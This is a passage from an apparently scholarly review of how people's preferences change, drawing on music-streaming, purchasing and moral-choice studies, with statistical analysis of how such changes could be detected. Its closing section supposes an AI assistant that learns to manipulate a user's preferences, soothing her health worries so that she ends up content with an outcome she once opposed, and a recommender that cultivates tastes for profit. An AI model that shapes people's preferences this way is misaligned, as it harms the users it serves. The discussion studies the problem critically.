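Most earlier research found that buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again. Levine and Seiler got the same result for bottled water when they used the standard method, which relies on price changes. They argue that this method can mislead because discounts may coincide with advertising or better shelf positions that continue after the discounts end.

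The immediate reversal is compatible with brand preferences forming slowly after a move. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' model, a year-long price cut raises a brand's share from 0.50 to 0.56, but the share falls back to 0.501 when the old price returns, so one unusual purchase would have almost no effect.

A longer shortage may have lasting effects. Levine and Seiler describe research by Figueroa and colleagues on an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands and caused shortages for several weeks. Afterwards, the two brands had lost market share to smaller ones. Figueroa and colleagues concluded that drinkers had come to value the brands differently. This is the best candidate in these records for a lasting jump in taste. However, market shares combine many buyers' purchases, and shops may have let the smaller brands keep some of the space they gained during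 the shortage.

A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in preference. A system that learns from a sales log needs data on which options were in stock and at what price. Otherwise it may infer that a household no longer likes its usual brand of water when the shop has run out of it. Systems that learn from comparisons avoid part of this problem because they offer both options themselves.

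### Disrupted routines

Travel and lockdowns change people's daily routines but not the songs available on their phones. Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, followed 44,794 users of the streaming service Deezer in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. They mapped songs so that those people tended to play in the same sessions were close together. They defined a listener's taste in a given month as the average position of the songs the listener had played, and exploration as the distance between that position and the listener's average over the previous six months.

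People explored more in months when they travelled further from home, and their listening moved towards the tastes of the places they visited. That seems to conflict with the Spotify results, where even a permanent move had no detectable effect at first. One possible reason is that a map of individual songs can show changes that don't appear in data on 200 broad genres. Another is that many of the trips were to foreign cities, and musical tastes can differ more between countries than between American states.

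Exploration also rose during the first lockdowns in March and April 2020. To check whether lockdown was the cause, Kim and colleagues compared South Africa, which imposed a strict national lockdown, with Australia, which had similar musical tastes but milder restrictions. Exploration rose by 0.023 more in South Africa, on a scale where 0 means the usual music and values close to 1 mean entirely different music.

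Measured exploration rose again when countries reopened, but this rise is hard to interpret. By June, the previous six months included the lockdown, so a listener who went back to their old favourites would also have appeared to explore. The measure therefore cannot show whether a change in listening lasted.

Evidence also conflicts on how lockdown affected musical tastes. Ghaffari, Khan and colleagues (2023) studied 37,328 people in 45 countries who used Last.fm, a site that logs what people play on other services. They found that users listened to less music during the first wave of lockdowns, and that the music they played was less varied and less novel.

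The best evidence that lockdown changes reversed is about when people listened, not what they played. In *Disruptions in Music Listening Behaviors During Lockdowns*, Gallinari Safar, Gauvin and Louail (2025) analysed the records of 9,821 French Deezer subscribers from 2019 to 2023. The median listening time stayed at about five hours a week before, during and after the lockdowns, but during the first lockdown about a third of subscribers listened less than usual and a quarter listened more.

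Gallinari Safar and colleagues also measured each person's listening rhythm from the gaps between sessions. They compared it with the same person's rhythm at the same time in other years, which removes most seasonal effects. The first lockdown disrupted these rhythms more than any other period. The disruption lasted more than four weeks for half of the subscribers, while a quarter had none. The four-week figure is approximate because each measurement covered two months of listening. Rhythms then returned to their earlier patterns, and the later lockdowns had no comparable effect. The researchers do not claim that lockdown caused the changes, because they had no comparison group.

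### Age and the music of youth

*Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj et al., 2025) examines how musical taste varies with age, using 15 years of Last.fm data. The records contain 542 million plays by more than 40,000 users, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. Young people mostly played current popular music. The range of artists and genres widened in early adulthood and narrowed later, as tastes became more individual. Older listeners still played new music but kept returning to songs from their youth.

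These results suggest that tastes drift over decades, but there may also be a turning point. In *Our favourite songs don't disappear* (2025), Bruce Ferwerda, one of the researchers, says he was most surprised by "how dramatically music preferences change after the age of 40". The average could bend at 40 even if no individual changed suddenly at that age, because everyone might change gradually or each generation might have different habits.

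Some apparent drift may occur without any change in preference. Way and colleagues found that listeners especially like music released when they were between 10 and 20. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) describes a similar pattern among Chinese listeners, with older users paying more attention to older songs. Someone who loved a new song at 18 and still loves it at 50 is now listening to 32-year-old music, though their opinion of the song hasn't changed.

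The catalogue that listeners choose from also changes. Way and colleagues found that 28% of all plays were of songs less than a year old, and that people of every age mostly played recent music. A listener can therefore have constant preferences among old songs and still change what they play as new ones come out. The three models don't describe this change, because they assume a fixed set of K options.

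### Genres that leave and return

Over shorter periods, people's listening changes a great deal. Marey, Laclau and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning*, studied 2,000 Deezer users who played music from 350 genres over 17 months, averaging about 700 plays a month each. They tried to predict each user's mix of genres in the final month.

A forecast that each user would repeat the previous month's mix put 37% of listening in the wrong genres, compared with 69% for a forecast that gave everyone the same popular mix. The previous month's listening is therefore a useful guide to an individual's taste, although more than a third of listening shifts to different genres within a month.

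Much of this change came from genres that a person stopped playing entirely or came back to. Marey and colleagues trained a model to predict both events from the genres that a user tended to play one after another. They called the returns "appearances" and counted only genres that the user had played in an earlier month but not in the latest one. Given one genre that appeared and one that didn't, their model ranked them correctly 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the simple forecast.

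The new model improved overall accuracy only slightly, putting 35% of listening in the wrong genres instead of 37%. On a smaller Last.fm dataset, its overall forecasts were slightly worse than the simple ones. The results still show that a listener who doesn't play a genre for a month hasn't necessarily abandoned it. They may have tired of it for a while, as models of satiation assume, or play it only in certain moods.

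Other returns are seasonal. Kim and colleagues found that exploration rose around the winter holidays, when people play music that they ignore for the rest of the year. A system that treated each December's listening as a lasting change of taste would be wrong when the holiday music started and again when it stopped.

### Which model suits each pattern

The records show drift, lasting jumps, jumps that reverse, and recurring cycles. To see which model suits each pattern, we again use imaginary people who make 10,000 comparisons between A and B, this time spread evenly over ten years. As before, the first person's preference drifts evenly and the second's jumps once. The third picks A with probability 0.65, except during one unusual fortnight, when the probability is 0.35. The fourth makes the same temporary switch every December. The table gives rough upper limits on dynamic regret, again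 without constants.

| Pattern | Closest examples in the records | Switching bound | Variation bound | Static bound plus loss of best fixed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Brand purchases in the decades after a move | 14,142 | 391 | 516 |
| Lasting jump | Brand purchases on arrival, perhaps Chilean beer | 200 | 391 | 891 |
| Jump and return | Bottled water in a hurricane, listening rhythms in lockdown | 245 | 493 | 147 |
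| Yearly cycle | Holiday music | 632 | 1,045 | 266 |

As before, the slow-drift model gives the lowest limit for the person whose tastes drift, and the switching model gives the lowest for the person whose tastes jump and stay changed. The adversarial model gives the lowest limit for the other two people, because a system that always offers A loses little when a change in taste is short. It loses about 6 in the unusual fortnight and 125 over ten Decembers. Neither person has a significant shift, since A never becomes unsafe. If the yearly change lasted six months instead of one, always offering A would lose 750, and the switching model would give a lower limit than the adversarial model.

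The jump in brand purchases after people move is the switching model's best example, because it is large, sudden and lasting. It is also the most doubtful, because it probably reflects a change in what the shops sell and promote. A system that only predicts purchases can treat the jump as a switch, but one meant to learn what people want should record where they live and shop, and model their preferences as changing much more slowly.

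Recording the date helps with yearly cycles, just as recording the hour helps with daily ones. With separate estimates, the limits are about 41 for December and 135 for the rest of the year, a total of 176, compared with 266 for the best of the three models. This doesn't work for genres that return at irregular times. For those, a system could keep its old estimates and check whether one of them fits again, but the switching and variation bounds treat a return to an old taste as a change to a new one.

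## Whether choices can reveal the shape of change

Researchers who study surveys and sales records often have information that a learning system lacks, such as when an election took place or which brands were out of stock. The system may have only a list of a person's choices. If that list were enough to determine whether the person's preferences drift or jump, the designer wouldn't have to choose a model in advance.

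### Changed answers about kidney transplants

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life gained, dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five planned sessions of 60 comparisons each. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and the study lasted up to two weeks.

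Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Keswani and colleagues counted how often participants departed from their own most frequent answer to each. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20% across the comparisons, and was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult, weighed more features or took longer to decide.

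These rates don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Someone whose probability of picking a given patient stays at 0.9 departs from their usual answer about 10% of the time. But 20% is a lot of inconsistency, since even someone who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their usual answer only about 34% of the time over three sessions. That figure is below 50% because the usual answer is defined as whichever patient they picked more often.

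Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but its figures show a decline.) The decline is better evidence of change, because random error would affect neighbouring and distant sessions equally.

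They then divided the participants into four groups, splitting them at the median on both measures.

| Repeated answers | Models from session to session | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many features throughout, with little change |
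| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

To see how instability affects a learning system, Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group.

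A higher error rate can also result from noise alone. If someone picks A with a constant probability of 0.65, no system can predict more than 65% of their picks on average. Stronger evidence of change is that predictions for the most unstable group got worse as time passed after training, and this trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. The evidence that this group kept changing how much importance they gave to features is less convincing, because the measure is a running total of differences between sessions and would grow even if those differences were only estimation error.

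Keswani and colleagues caution that their data don't show why people changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Those who kept changing may not have formed a view yet, or they may have considered each case afresh. The researchers call this uncertainty "a fundamental limitation of choice-based preference learning". It makes choosing a method harder, because discounting old answers is suitable when people really change their minds, while a method that tolerates wrong answers is better when the changes are noise.

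### How many comparisons it takes

Even if we ignore the reasons for a change, its shape is hard to identify. Suppose a person chooses between the same two options, A and B, n times, and the probability of picking A is near one half but changes by Δ at the midpoint. To detect the change, a system can compare how often the person picked A before and after the midpoint.

If we count a pick of A as 1 and a pick of B as 0, each answer has a variance of about ¼. The share of A picks in each half is an average of n/2 answers, so its variance is ¼ ÷ (n/2) = 1/(2n). The difference between the two shares has twice that variance, 1/n, so its standard error is 1/√n.

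At the usual 5% level, the system reports a change if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real change 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That gives

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)/√n, so n ≈ 7.85/Δ².

For Δ = 0.2, the system needs about 196 comparisons.

It takes more data to show that the change was a step and not a steady drift, because a sloping line can imitate a step quite well. The line closest to a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 falls steadily from 0.65 to 0.35. To see how close it comes, let time run from −½ to ½, and let the step equal −½ in the first half and ½ in the second. Time then has a variance of 1/12, the step has a variance of 1/4, and their covariance is 1/8. The line accounts for a share of

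(1/8)² / (1/12 · 1/4) = 3/4

of the step's variation. Only a quarter is left to distinguish the two shapes, so the system needs four times as many comparisons:

n ≈ 31.4/Δ².

For Δ = 0.2, that is 785.

Education researchers face the same problem when pupils above a cut-off score receive extra help, because they must separate a jump at the cut-off from the general slope of the results. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a technical report for the US Department of Education, also gives a factor of exactly four when scores are evenly spread and the cut-off is in the middle.

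Proving that a change was gradual is even harder. If the probability falls in a straight line by Δ, ruling out a single step at the midpoint takes about 94.2/Δ² comparisons. It takes this many because a line varies only a third as much as a step of the same total size, and a step can account for three-quarters of the line's variation.

| Size of change Δ | To detect a step | To tell a step from a drift | To tell a drift from a step |
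|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 12,560 | 37,680 |
| 0.10 | 785 | 3,140 | 9,420 |
| 0.20 | 196 | 785 | 2,355 |
| 0.30 | 87 | 349 | 1,047 |

A system that asks for one comparison a day would take just over two years to collect 785. The Dutch data on universalism implied a change of roughly 0.05 over a decade. If a change of that size happened in one step, the system would need almost nine years to detect it and 34 years to distinguish it from a drift.

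These figures rest on favourable assumptions. The person compares the same two options every time, whereas a system with ten options has 45 pairs to watch. Each answer is independent of the others, preferences change only once, and the system knows that any step came at the midpoint. If it doesn't know the date, it has to test many dates. Each test could show an apparent change by chance, so the system needs stronger evidence. The number of possible date combinations grows quickly when there may be several steps. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models*, calculate that five steps in 100 observations can fall on more than 75 million combinations of dates.

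Answers are less noisy when the choice probability is far from one half, so around 0.9 the system would need only about 36% as many comparisons as near one half. A step is also easier to distinguish from a straight-line drift when it comes early or late. With Δ = 0.2, a step a quarter of the way through takes about 262 comparisons to detect and about 600 to distinguish from such a drift. But real drift may not follow a straight line. If it follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, it can look almost exactly like a step.

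A system can detect a change without knowing its shape. Elliott and Müller compared statistical tests designed for different kinds of lasting change, including rare large steps, frequent small ones and smooth transitions. They proved that with enough data, the best test for any one kind detects the others equally well. A positive result therefore gives little information about which kind occurred. Their proof covers linear models with normally distributed noise, so it applies only approximately to choices between two options.

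### How the sampling interval decides the label

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how often someone measures it. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) studied this with daily diaries in which parents of 11 infants recorded skills such as sitting, standing and walking. Of the 261 records, each following one skill in one child, only about 16% showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the skill came and went, and one infant alternated 21 times between standing and not standing.

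Adolph and colleagues then deleted entries to imitate less frequent observation. About half of the fluctuating records appeared to show a single abrupt change with one observation a week, and 91% did with one a month.

Height measurements can mislead in the opposite direction, by making sudden growth look gradual. Adolph and colleagues describe research in which infants measured daily grew by as much as 1.65 centimetres in a day, then not at all for days or weeks. The same growth looks smooth when researchers measure children every few months or once a year. Infrequent observation therefore tends to make a yes-or-no record look like a switch and a series of small jumps look like drift.

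The same change in a person's preferences can look like slow drift or a sudden switch, depending on how often a system learns and which answers it uses. Suppose a person's probability of picking A falls steadily from 0.65 to 0.35 over 90 days in the middle of a year. A system that learns daily tracks a decline of about 0.003 a day, which fits the slow-drift model. A developer who retrains a model every January on December's answers gets 0.65 one year and 0.35 the next, which looks like a single switch. Training on each full year's answers instead gives 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, which looks like two smaller switches.

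Measuring more often helps only if it yields enough answers. Even if the system had the exact probabilities from before and after the change, it would need about 260 comparisons during those 90 days, or about three a day, to tell a steady fall from a sudden drop in the middle. With one comparison a day, it could detect that the person had changed, but probably not whether the change was gradual or sudden.

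A designer should therefore describe a change relative to the time between updates. If the yearly model gets no new data until January, a gradual change and an overnight one leave it equally out of date. For the daily learner, the difference determines whether last week's answers are still useful.

### Other evidence a system could collect

A system could ask the same question twice in one session and again weeks later. If the person's preference hasn't changed, two answers should disagree equally often whether they are minutes or weeks apart. If the person's probability of choosing A falls from 0.65 to 0.35, two answers from the same period disagree 45.5% of the time and answers from different periods 54.5%. The gap of 9 points is Δ², the square of the change in probability, so it is small and the method is inefficient for one person. The method is more useful for a group in which some people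 move towards A and others towards B, because the group's average can stay the same while each person's answers disagree more often across periods. A third round of questions can show whether a change lasted, as in Kiley and Vaisey's work with surveys.

The system could also ask people for their reasons. Someone might explain that they had read about transplant waiting lists, or admit that they had stopped reading the descriptions. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting such explanations, but their results suggest some caution. They asked people who had completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced their choices. The ratings matched the choices least well among people who gave stable answers, apparently because these people used few features but said more had mattered. That difference was only borderline significant, and the question was about how people decided,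 not why their choices had changed.

Response times are another possible source, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a standard model of decision-making in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. If the options' scores differ by r, the average decision time, in arbitrary units, is

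tanh(r/2)/(2r),

which rises to ¼ as r approaches zero.

Decision times could help separate drift from a jump. A person who drifts from picking A 88% of the time to picking it 12% of the time passes through indifference, so by this formula their average decision time would rise by about 31% and then fall again. If they jumped straight from one preference to the other, there would be no slow period. For a milder change, from 65% to 35%, drift would slow decisions by only about 3%, which would be hard to detect because individual response times vary so much.

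Response times have shown promise for a related problem, predicting the choices of people unlike those in a model's training data. In data on 42 people's food choices, a language model given 16 examples of such people's choices was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% when it also had their response times. But this tested the model on new people rather than on people who had changed their minds. Response times may also be difficult to collect reliably outside a laboratory, because a slow answer there may only mean that the person was interrupted.

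### Which changes a system should follow

Even if a system knows that a change is real and lasting, acting on it may not be right. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Alice may have changed her mind, or she may be giving in to the temptation she wanted help resisting.

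One answer is to follow Alice's latest preference, which respects her freedom to reconsider and would be the natural rule if systems only observed people. But a system trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She could end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

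If the system stuck to her original preference, she would have no room to reconsider, and regular retraining may not solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has kept someone in a particular state of mind, that person may ask to stay in it when the developer next collects their preferences.

Another approach is to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. A person who tries oysters and likes them has learned something about their tastes, and the system should update. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this avoids the harder cases. Well-informed people can still change through drift, a deliberate decision or a transforming experience, and having more information would not determine which of their preferences to serve.

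A designer could instead accept only changes that would have happened without the system. That rules out manipulation by the system, but also much of the benefit of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. The system would also have to estimate how each person would have developed without it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible change from manipulation and emphasises that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. Alice's first instruction expresses one, since she doesn't want a passing craving to override her plan.

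Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this idea. They reject Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule, which requires every possible self to approve, because it would often recommend doing nothing. They argue that systems inevitably influence people, so designers should limit and direct that influence. Under their proposal, a system may pursue a person's well-being only if it does not increase conflict between momentary wants and long-term values, does not shift preferences too far, and produces a result the person endorses on reflection.

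For Alice, this would favour the original plan if she still cares about her health, and the new request if she has thought it over and decided the diet isn't worth it. The weakness is that Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement from the person's final point of view, which the system may have shaped. Their limit on influence is meant to prevent abuse, but someone has to decide where to set it. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that they have not tested on people.

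A system can't tell from the shape of a change alone whether it should follow it. A taste that a recommender has cultivated for profit and one that has matured with experience can both develop slowly. A person's preferences may also change overnight because of bad news or a misleading advertisement. To tell these cases apart, a system needs to know what caused the change, including what it showed the person beforehand.

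It can also ask Alice, although the wording may affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. Similarly, Alice might give different answers on the same evening to "Do you still want to keep to your health plan?" and "Shall I order your usual burger?"
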